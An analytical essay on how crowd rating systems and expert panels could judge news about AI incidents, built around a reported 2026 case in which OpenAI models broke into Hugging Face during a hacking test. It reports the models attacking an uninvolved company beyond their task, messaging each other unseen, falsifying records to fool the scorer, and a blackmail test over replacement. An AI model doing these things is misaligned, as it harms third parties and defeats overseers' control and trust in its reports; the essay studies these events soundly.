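*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the fullest accounts, which appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis of how the models had behaved.

By then, people had made at least six claims about the incident. The table shows who could know whether each was true and what each kind of crowd judgment could add.

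| Claim | Who could know | Source rating | Item rating | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion happened | Both companies | Reassurance about a strange story | A useful accuracy score | Links to both companies' statements |
| OpenAI had switched off safeguards | OpenAI | Very little | A useful score after OpenAI's disclosure | Which safeguards were off |
| The models "went rogue" | Depends on what "rogue" means | Nothing | An average of different questions | What the models did |
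| It was a publicity stunt | OpenAI, though outsiders can test parts of it | Nothing | An average of two different claims | Evidence against staging |
| It shows a "critical" capability | People able to test the models | Nothing | Mostly guesses | The official definition |
| Worse will follow | Nobody yet | Nothing | A measure of worry | Who is predicting it, and why |

### What the companies could confirm

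The intrusion almost certainly happened. Hugging Face, the victim, reported it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so its account did not depend on OpenAI's.

Raters could still have got this wrong at first. In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Nolan (2026) remarked that the news sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. People who judge headlines by plausibility would tend to mark down a true story like this. A source rating could help, because a good score for the outlet would give doubtful readers a reason to take the headline seriously.

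The claim that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards is true but incomplete. In July, OpenAI said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. But it had also tried to keep the models off the internet. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company's systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

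The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a lot. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

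A good note about all this could be short:

*OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test but tried to keep the models off the internet. It says nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.*

This note would easily fit within Meta's limit of 500 characters, and readers would learn more from it than from a score. But the statements about safeguards and instructions come from OpenAI. If OpenAI had left out something important, raters who checked the note against the company's website would all have missed it, however many there were.

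Early notes can also go out of date. In July OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and journalists repeated this. In August METR and Redwood found that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers. According to Forlini, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. In its August account, OpenAI mentioned both motives. It also disclosed that its version of the test did not include the check the models were trying to get past, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

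If someone had written a note on 22 July saying that the models were looking for the answers, it would have had a good source and might well have won support from all sides. X would normally have locked the note's status around 5 August, three weeks before the new evidence appeared. A source rating wouldn't have helped readers spot the problem either, because *Fortune* published both the early explanation and the correction.

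### Did the models "go rogue"?

The headline of Nolan's article in *Fortune* said that the models "went rogue". Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* took the opposite view, but experts in the two articles said much the same thing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan that the models had kept to the goal OpenAI set and pursued it in an unexpected way. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that the models had not developed their own agenda. He compared them to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs to the park because someone left the garden gate open.

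An accuracy score would hide why the headlines conflict. Suppose half of the raters think "rogue" means "out of control" and give the *Fortune* headline 6 out of 7, while the other half think it means "with its own agenda" and give it 2. The average is 4, the same as if everybody had been unsure. If the first half gave the Live Science headline 2 and the second half gave it 6, it would also average 4. Readers would see two contradictory headlines with identical scores, although the raters might agree about every fact.

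To judge the claim, we have to separate at least three meanings of "rogue":

- **Out of control.** The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until about a week later, and OpenAI itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".
- **Pursuing their own goals.** Here the evidence is mixed. The models started with the task OpenAI had given them, but they found a way to exchange messages, and some then stopped working on their own problems and began gathering access and information for the group.
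- **Malicious.** The published accounts contain no good evidence that the models wanted to hurt anyone. Some refused to take part, and one called the others' behaviour "clearly unethical".

The August evidence, which wasn't available when Buckley made his comparison, weakens it. A dog doesn't know that the park is off limits, but one of the models wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour, but that remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models simply took an instruction too literally.

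Other experts dislike the word "rogue" because they think it shifts blame from the company to the machine. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued this in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, saying people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, told an interviewer that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. The institute quotes her as saying that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

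Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that this affects which laws people ask for. A law requiring a "kill switch" sounds sensible if the problem is an unstoppable machine, but requiring incident reports, independent audits and compensation for victims makes more sense if the problem is a careless company. Klonick concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open".

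OpenAI's later account supports much of this criticism. In late May, one of its teams noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. Still, "left the door open" is too simple, because the models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, which takes considerable skill.

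Cools also claims that the models followed specific instructions in their prompt. This is harder to assess because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI had not published the prompt by the end of August. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown, told NPR that the models seemed to have carried out the hack by themselves, though he added "as far as we can tell".

OpenAI could have been careless and also have lost control of its models. Casey Newton makes this point in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He thinks that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they don't fully control them. A note that read "the models didn't go rogue, OpenAI was careless" would therefore present a false choice, even if each half was defensible.

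Notes could still correct specific errors in how people use the word "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the claim to OpenAI, but the company's written disclosure of 21 July doesn't contain the word. A note could point this out and link to the disclosure, and raters could check it in a minute.

Raters of such notes may be divided more by whether they trust AI companies than by party politics. Klonick recounts that a Democrat and a Republican jointly proposed a kill-switch law the day after OpenAI's announcement. X's single viewpoint factor can't fully represent disagreement over trust in AI companies.

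### Was it a publicity stunt?

People who call the incident a publicity stunt may mean that OpenAI staged it, or that OpenAI used a real failure to advertise its models. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

The intrusion is very unlikely to have been staged. Hugging Face itself discovered it and reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then had to admit that it had failed to notice its own models attacking another company, which looks bad to business customers. It also says it paused some of its training to improve security. Platformer calls the staging theory "ridiculous", and Klonick, who is much more critical of OpenAI, doesn't believe it either.

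The weaker claim is more reasonable. Klonick writes that OpenAI's "apology doubles as an advertisement", because readers learn from it that the models were good enough to hack a real company by accident. She also notes that OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams access to its models. Buckley told Live Science that people should separate the technical evidence from the marketing. Newton accepts that OpenAI might gain from looking powerful, but doubts that the gain outweighs the harm of looking unable to control its models.

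A note linking to Hugging Face's earlier disclosure could rebut the theory that the hack was staged, but it couldn't settle whether OpenAI's tone was self-serving, which is a matter of interpretation. An item rating would be worse, because a low score for the headline "OpenAI's hack was a marketing stunt" might lead readers to dismiss the reasonable criticism of OpenAI's tone along with the conspiracy theory.

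Readers might also want to know the interests of the people making these arguments. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Newton discloses this at the top of the column. Hugging Face promotes openly available AI models, and its executives argued that the attack showed why defenders need them. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but a single trust score for a publication would not reveal them.

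### How capable, and what comes next?

The claim that the models had reached a "critical" level of capability refers to OpenAI's safety policy, which defines several levels of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The policy requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the classification could be expensive.

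Newton reports in Platformer that AI safety experts thought the models had crossed this line, and finds that plausible. The models did exploit unknown flaws without human help. But the definition also requires "many", "hardened" and "critical" systems. The published accounts describe successful attacks on a few companies, and it is debatable whether a website that hosts AI models is critical in the way a power grid is. The models came much closer to meeting the definition than many people expected, but the incident doesn't prove that they met it.

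OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under this policy. Its August summary says that a newer class of models, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities, but doesn't say this of the models behind the break-in. Only people who can test those models could determine whether they have such abilities, and even they might struggle. Nolan reports that METR could not confidently measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because it tried to cheat so often.

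A crowd's average answer would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the models were critical. A note quoting OpenAI's definition would be more useful, because readers may otherwise assume that "critical" means "very serious".

A forecast that worse will follow can't be checked against facts yet, but many informed people are worried. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, told Nolan that recent models break their users' rules more often as they become more autonomous. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models to reach similar capabilities soon. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the incident may be the last such warning.

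Some evidence suggests that the incident was not isolated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. This shows that misbehaviour is fairly common, but not that the next case will be more serious.

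Even experts' sense of what would count as "worse" can quickly become outdated. In July, Ó hÉigeartaigh told Nolan that researchers worry more about models that pretend to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and that he saw no sign of scheming in this case. A month later the investigators reported that the models had altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer. This was closer to what he described than he could have known from what OpenAI had published, though not quite the same, because the models were still trying to pass OpenAI's test.

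### When the facts are right but the setting is missing

Another problem is that accurate reports of an AI test can leave out how the test worked. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. The model did write the threats, but Anthropic had invented the engineer, the affair it threatened to reveal and the company where the engineer worked, and had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

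The headline "AI model tries to blackmail engineer" would deserve a high accuracy score, but it could make readers think a real person had been threatened. Anthropic's own report describes the set-up, so a note could explain it in one sentence. People who find the result alarming and people who find it contrived could both accept that sentence. Notes could probably improve this kind of AI story most.

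The same kind of detail is easy to lose from other stories. Nolan describes an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model that escaped from its test environment and emailed a researcher. She also explains that Anthropic had instructed it to try to escape. Someone summarising the article in a post could leave out that instruction without writing anything false.

But readers can also overapply this lesson. Someone who remembers the blackmail story might dismiss the Hugging Face incident as "only a test". OpenAI was running a test, but the models attacked a real company that had no part in it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that this concerned her most. A note that said only "this happened during a test" would be accurate but would probably worsen readers' understanding.

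### What raters know about AI

Surveys suggest that many potential raters know less about AI than they think. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, a period that included the Hugging Face disclosures. Fifty-nine per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got an average of 48% right. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49%.

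Someone who guessed on every statement would get 50% right on average. A majority vote magnifies any small tendency to be right or wrong, so a crowd is useful when its members are right slightly more than half the time. The table shows how often the majority would be right about a true-or-false statement if everyone judged it independently.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 101 people is right | Majority of 1,001 people is right |
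|---|---|---|
| 48% | 34% | 10% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |

We can't apply the first row directly to the Rutgers survey. Its 48% average probably combines statements that most people got right with others that most got wrong, and some people may have admitted that they didn't know. People rating a note can also look things up. But the survey undermines the assumption that a large enough crowd will be right about AI, and it suggests that recruiting regular AI users wouldn't help much.

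In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". In the argument about rogue models, people who believe this may find it obvious that the models were following instructions. They might rate a note as helpful for saying so, although OpenAI says nobody directed the attack.

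A few days after OpenAI's announcement, YouGov surveyed 1,559 American adults about AI. It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, and that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. The published summary has no question about Hugging Face, so it doesn't show whether people knew that the models had been taking a test or that some safeguards were off.

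The gap between the parties is modest, so notes about AI may divide raters less sharply than notes about elections do, which would help bridging. But widespread worry could also bias raters in both parties. If most people in both parties already think AI is moving too fast, a note that exaggerates a danger could win support from both sides.

### Evidence that only the company holds

Better-informed raters would still lack much of the evidence. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI invited them and gave them records of what the models did and wrote. OpenAI also limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, although the models had begun leaving one another messages in May. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigators to have much wider access, including permission to run the models and study their training data.

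Private evidence can change how experts judge an AI company's safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models but kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the private version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

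People who rated Anthropic's monitoring from the public report would all lack the same examples, so they would probably rate it too favourably. Notes would have the same problem, because a note needs a source that raters can open. A note could now cite METR's review, but before the review appeared, nobody outside Anthropic and METR could have written an equally informed note.

The reviewers based their review only on Anthropic's private report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Readers have to rely on the reviewers' account of the withheld examples, so even with a well-sourced note, they would be trusting METR instead of Anthropic.

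Experts with access to private information can still disagree. Anthropic shared its private report and extensive other data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). The section concerned the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

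This is the same kind of question as whether OpenAI's models were "critical". Raters who said Anthropic's models had probably crossed the threshold would look more accurate against an expert benchmark from METR than against one from Anthropic.

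## Designs that could work where experts are few

Researchers have suggested ways to get more out of the evidence raters can see and to make better use of the few available experts, though no rating system can show people evidence that an AI company keeps private. The table lists six designs, the failure each addresses and the evidence for each design so far. None of the tests covered AI incidents separately.

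| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower questions | Raters can't judge technical claims | One small pilot on climate articles, with weak results |
| Weighting raters by reliability | Careless, partisan or coordinated raters | Tests on past ratings and simulated attacks |
| Bridging on two axes | Disagreements that don't follow party lines | Tests of how well it predicts ratings, but not of a publication rule |
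| Publishing by precedent | Good notes with too few ratings | A replay of past ratings |
| Expert panels with crowd triage | Questions that only specialists can judge | Panels already review climate and health news; crowd triage is only proposed |
| Incident records | Facts scattered across many stories | Databases exist; using them to guide raters is only proposed |

### Narrower questions

Few people can judge whether an article about an AI model's hacking abilities is credible, but many can check whether it links to the developer's report. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that their lay raters agreed more with journalists than with climate scientists, and suggested asking crowds about specific signs of credibility instead of credibility itself.

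They tried this on their 50 climate articles. Raters judged how much each headline was clickbait, how emotional it was, how well it represented the article, and how emotional the short summary beneath it was. Their answers correlated poorly to moderately with the experts' credibility ratings. The question about whether the headline represented the article worked best, but raters agreed least on it (0.16 to 0.19, where 1 is complete agreement). They agreed much more on how emotional the headlines were (around 0.5), but those ratings were of little use for judging credibility.

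All four questions asked for an impression. People may agree more about what is on the page, so an untested form for AI incidents could ask:

1. Does the article link to the original document, such as the developer's report?
2. Can you tell whether the event happened in a test?
3. Can you tell whether it affected real people or outside systems?
4. Can you tell what people had instructed the AI to do?
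5. Does the journalist quote an expert who is independent of the developer and its competitors?

The third question is there because "it was only a test" can mislead readers, as it would have when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Five questions shouldn't be too many, since Soprano and colleagues found that crowds could rate seven qualities of a statement separately.

Suppose a company tests an AI booking assistant on a simulated hospital. Testers tell it to cut waiting times, and it deletes the bookings of the invented patients who would have waited longest. Two articles appear:

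- **"AI wipes patients off hospital list to hit target."** The journalist mentions the instruction to cut waiting times and quotes a university researcher, but doesn't explain that the hospital was simulated or link to the company's report.
- **"AI assistant deleted invented patients' bookings in developer's test."** The journalist links to the report and describes the set-up, but quotes only the company.

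| Question | "AI wipes patients" | "AI assistant deleted" |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the original document | No | Yes |
| Clear whether it was a test | No | Yes |
| Clear whether it affected anyone real | No | Yes |
| Clear what the AI's instructions were | Yes | Yes |
| Independent expert | Yes | No |

Readers of the first article would learn that raters couldn't tell whether any real patients lost their bookings, which is more useful than a low accuracy score. Readers of the second would learn that nobody outside the company had commented. A platform should show these answers separately, because if it added them up, a journalist who copied a detailed press release could score four out of five.

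Large crowds should also be good at questions like these. If each person answers correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 15 people will be right 99.6% of the time. The 80% is a guess, but it seems reasonable for finding a link. It is less likely to hold for the fifth question, because an article may not mention who funds the expert.

The form can't show whether the developer's report is true. Editors might also add a link and a quotation just to score well, though doing so would improve most articles.

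### Giving reliable raters more influence

Since September 2022, X has checked how often people's ratings match the final verdicts when it decides who may write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues looked for signs that this rule had made people conform. They followed 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change. The correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the smaller side of the main divide also turned away from controversial notes more than other raters.

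The researchers think these raters were anticipating the majority's verdict. But the fall in the correlation could also mean people were rating more fairly. X relaxed its standard for helpful notes at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so the rule may not have caused the change.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead of by how often they agree with the outcome. The system first fits X's usual formula and records how far each rating is from its prediction. It squares these errors and averages them to get a variance for each rater. It then fits the formula again with a weight for each rater:

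weight = 1 ÷ variance of the rater's errors

If one person's ratings are always 0.1 away from the prediction, the variance is 0.01 and the weight is 100. If another person's ratings are always 0.5 away, the variance is 0.25 and the weight is 4. The first person's ratings therefore count 25 times as much.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. That result doesn't show that the method would choose more accurate notes, and the researchers did not test whether it would stop people from conforming.

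The method protects people whose disagreement with the majority is predictable, but it could still penalise an expert who disagrees only on a subject they know well. Suppose an AI researcher rates 100 notes. On 90 of them, the ratings differ from the prediction by 0.1. On the other ten, which are technical, the researcher sees mistakes that others miss, and the ratings differ by 0.8. The variance is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.073, so the researcher's weight drops from 100 to about 14. The researcher loses most of their influence because of the ten notes on which it would have been most valuable.

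Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, have a different objection to a close relative of this method, which is that extreme partisans and people who call every note helpful are both very predictable. In ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, raters with more extreme viewpoints received sharply higher weights.

Goyal and colleagues instead add one number for each rater to X's formula:

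predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + (sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)

Sensitivity measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes, as the system estimates it, after removing leniency and viewpoint. X's formula in effect gives everyone a sensitivity of 1. Leaving out an adjustment that pulls everyone towards 1, the calculation is:

sensitivity = sum of (adjusted rating × note intercept) ÷ sum of (note intercept²)

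If two notes have intercepts of 0.5 and −0.5, a rater whose adjusted ratings are also 0.5 and −0.5 gets (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 1. A rater who tosses a coin for every rating will end up near 0.

In tests on 45 million ratings, this model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than a basic version of X's model to reach the same accuracy. That could help technical notes, which tend to attract few raters. However, the test covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings. It also measured accuracy by closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a consistently wrong model could still have done well. In simulated attacks by coordinated groups, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less with the new model, by one measure. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could first build a good reputation by rating honestly.

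Neither method has an independent source of truth. If an expert correctly sees that the crowd has the two notes in the example the wrong way round, the expert's adjusted ratings are −0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives −1, which the model replaces with 0, so the expert loses influence. Goyal and colleagues reply that such an expert will gain influence once later ratings move towards the expert's view. But the evidence about why OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face came out weeks after most people would have stopped rating notes about the attack.

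A platform could test raters by mixing in a few articles for which an editor has already completed the five-question form, then give more weight to raters whose answers match the editor's. This would reward careful reading without requiring anyone to settle whether a model "went rogue". Careful readers may not be better judges of disputed technical claims, though, so the platform would need to check whether they are before relying on them.

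### Agreement on more than one axis

Weighting raters won't help a note when good raters disagree about it for reasons other than party. If X added a second viewpoint factor, which might represent trust in institutions, it could require agreement across both divides or accept agreement across either one.

Suppose contributors write 100 notes. Thirty win support from both parties, 25 from both trusting and distrustful raters, and 15 meet both conditions.

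| Rule | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Agreement across parties only | 30 |
| Agreement across both divides | 15 |
| Agreement across either divide | 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 |

Requiring both makes it harder for a note to pass, while accepting either makes it easier. The ten extra notes in the example divide the parties. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published only 0.45% of such notes, which split left and right but not the second axis. They do not settle which rule would be better.

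X already runs separate models for some topics. A model for AI might find the divide between people who trust AI companies and people who don't, without X having to choose between the two rules. But it would need many ratings of notes about AI companies, and ratings of notes about deepfakes could easily far outnumber these.

Adding a factor can also make a model less accurate. Goyal and colleagues argue that extra factors may pick up noise because most people rate under 1% of notes. Their results are mixed. With two viewpoint factors instead of one, the basic model's error in predicting hidden ratings fell from 0.082 to 0.071. But its early estimates of a new note's quality got worse, with an error after 20 ratings of 0.54, compared with 0.47 for one factor. The two-factor model was slightly more accurate only by the time a note had 160 ratings. Readers of a breaking AI story might therefore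 wait longer for a note.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, tackles the waiting directly. X's penalty on large note intercepts means that its main model demands more support from notes with few ratings:

average support needed = 0.40 × (1 + 9 ÷ number of ratings)

Support means the average rating after the system removes the overall mean, leniency and viewpoint. A note with 200 ratings needs support of 0.42, while one with 50 needs 0.47. If the overall mean is 0.5 and raters are neither lenient nor strict, even unanimous approval gives support of only 0.5, so a note that everyone likes still needs 36 ratings. X added another model in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings, but many notes remain unpublished. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the main model's other conditions and found that a third had enough average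 support but too few ratings.

The proposed rule compares a new note's ratings with those of notes that X has already published. It describes each note with eight numbers, four for each side of the main divide:

- the strength of support
- the strength of opposition
- the number of raters
- the number of raters with strong viewpoints

To be published, the new note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as at least five notes that X published earlier. It must also have support equal to at least about eight typical ratings, and no note that X rejected may match or beat it on all eight numbers. Finally, it must still pass after the system adds one imaginary, strongly negative rating to either side.

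Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. Used alongside X's system, the rule would have published 35,945 more notes, an increase of 39%. When both published a note, the rule typically did so about an hour sooner.

X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, which gives a rough check on quality. These users rated the extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published. About a third of the extra notes would no longer have passed the rule by the time X locked their status, so publishing earlier means more mistakes. In simulations, the rule also made it harder for attackers to suppress notes but easier for them to get notes published. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's system, while five accounts could get 17.7% of their targeted notes published,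 compared with 4.0%.

Laprevotte's precedents are "evidential rather than topical", so a new kind of AI incident would have plenty of them. The first note about an AI breaking into a company could qualify because its ratings were as strong as those of five earlier notes about scams or fake videos. This lets the rule handle unfamiliar events, but it assumes that the same ratings mean the same thing on every subject. People can often see the flaws in a fake video, while thirty people who approve a note about OpenAI's safeguards may all be relying on one company statement. Under this rule, the July explanation that OpenAI's models wanted the test answers might have passed easily and sooner.

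Laprevotte suggests giving more weight to precedents with similar text. That could make the rule more cautious about AI incidents, but the first few incidents of a new kind would have hardly any close precedents.

### Expert panels with crowd triage

Some questions need specialists, no matter how a platform counts votes. Climate Feedback, which has scientists review news about climate change, shows how a few specialists can work together.

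Under the rules in Science Feedback's *Process*, editors choose claims and articles that are spreading widely or come from outlets with many readers. The public can also suggest items through an online form. Scientists then comment on each article and rate it from −2 (very low credibility) to +2 (very high). Reviewers need a doctorate and recent papers in leading journals, according to Climate Feedback's *A global network of scientists fact-checking climate change news*. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, explains that reviewers score articles independently and see one another's ratings only when everyone has finished, which stops a famous reviewer from swaying the rest.

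Science Feedback publishes the average of its reviewers' ratings unless the reviewers largely disagree, in which case it gives no rating and calls the review "debated". Without that exception, if half the panel rated an article +2 and half rated it −2, the article would get a 0, which on this scale means no significant errors but too little insight.

A panel on AI incidents could go further and publish each expert's name, verdict and reasons. If the question were whether OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of capability, readers might learn that all six experts accepted the account of the attack, but three doubted that Hugging Face counted as a critical system. Readers would then know what the experts disagreed about, which they can't learn from an average rating or a missing note.

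The panel's capacity is the main problem. When the Columbia Journalism Review profiled it, Climate Feedback had more than a hundred volunteers and reviewed one or two stories a week, usually with five or six scientists on each. At that pace, each volunteer would review a story about once every two to five months. With only 20 AI experts, each would review one every two to four weeks.

Such a panel would soon fall behind the news about AI risks. Allaham and colleagues collected 12,385 articles over 34 months, or about 84 a week, of which about 16 concerned system safety. Two reviews a week would cover about one in eight of the system safety articles, and the collection left out most of the articles the researchers had identified.

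Crowds could help choose what experts review. A platform could send experts widely shared posts whose notes have many ratings but no verdict, or articles whose lay ratings vary more than usual, since experts may disagree about those too. Science Feedback accepts suggestions from the public, but its editors decide what to review, so it hasn't tested this kind of triage. Editors would probably still need to add some items themselves, because volunteers tend to neglect claims that are hard to check.

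Choosing the experts would also be harder than in climate science. Many people with detailed knowledge of AI incidents work for AI companies or small research groups, and some rarely publish in journals. Requiring panel members to have published journal papers could exclude these people, but admitting them would bring more conflicts of interest. Publishing each member's employer, funders and investments would help readers judge those conflicts. Even a good panel would see only public documents unless a company gave it the kind of access that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood.

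Climate Feedback's reviewers annotate articles line by line with Hypothes.is, an open-source tool for commenting on web pages, so they don't depend on a social network to publish their comments. AI experts could do the same on a newspaper's website or a developer's blog. But NewsGuard's labels also appeared across the web and had little average effect on what people read or believed, so wider reach may not be enough.

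### Incident records as reference points

Experts could save time by reviewing each incident once instead of every article about it. A shared record could list what investigators have established, what is still disputed and which early claims were wrong. People writing notes could link to the record, and raters could check notes against it.

The AI Incident Database already groups news reports by event. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), it accepts reports of alleged harm and near misses involving AI, and human editors review submissions. Because the database accepts allegations, an entry shows that someone has reported an incident, not that the report is correct.

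Deciding what counts as an AI incident is difficult even for experienced editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats it as the foundational question of their work. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes adding a category of "issues" for reports of possible harm without a known harmful event. For example, reports about the facial recognition of Palestinians would be an issue until someone documented a case in which the system misidentified a person. Anthropic's blackmail test seems to fit this category too. The paper also proposes a "variants" category for incidents that closely resemble one already in the database, so that editors wouldn't have to investigate each one from scratch.

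The OECD's monitor relies much more on automation. It processes news in four-day windows, so later articles about an event can end up in a separate entry, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. This is a serious weakness for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where the facts took six weeks to come out. A reader could find the entry with the early explanation and never see the one with the correction.

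Automated records can also repeat the framing of the news. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* covers 2025 tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted shutdown or made blackmail threats. Its full title adds "Autonomous Behavior and Blackmail Threats". The AI-generated summary mentions "research experiments" but describes threats "against engineers" and omits that the engineer in Anthropic's test was fictional. The entry lists workers as the affected group and the harms as psychological and reputational, although no real engineer was threatened.

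The monitor sensibly classified the tests as a hazard, meaning that they could plausibly lead to harm, and not as an incident, because nobody had yet been harmed. The OECD also warns that entries don't represent its official views. But a note writer who cited this entry would be sending readers to a misleading account on an intergovernmental organisation's website. Raters using the five-question form could tell from the summary that the event happened in a test, but not what instructions the models had been given.

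A human editor could fix the entry with one sentence about the fictional engineer. Keeping a record of a live incident accurate takes more work, because someone has to merge duplicate entries, date each claim and update the record when new evidence appears. The note on an old post may be locked by then, but a reader who followed its link would still find the correction.
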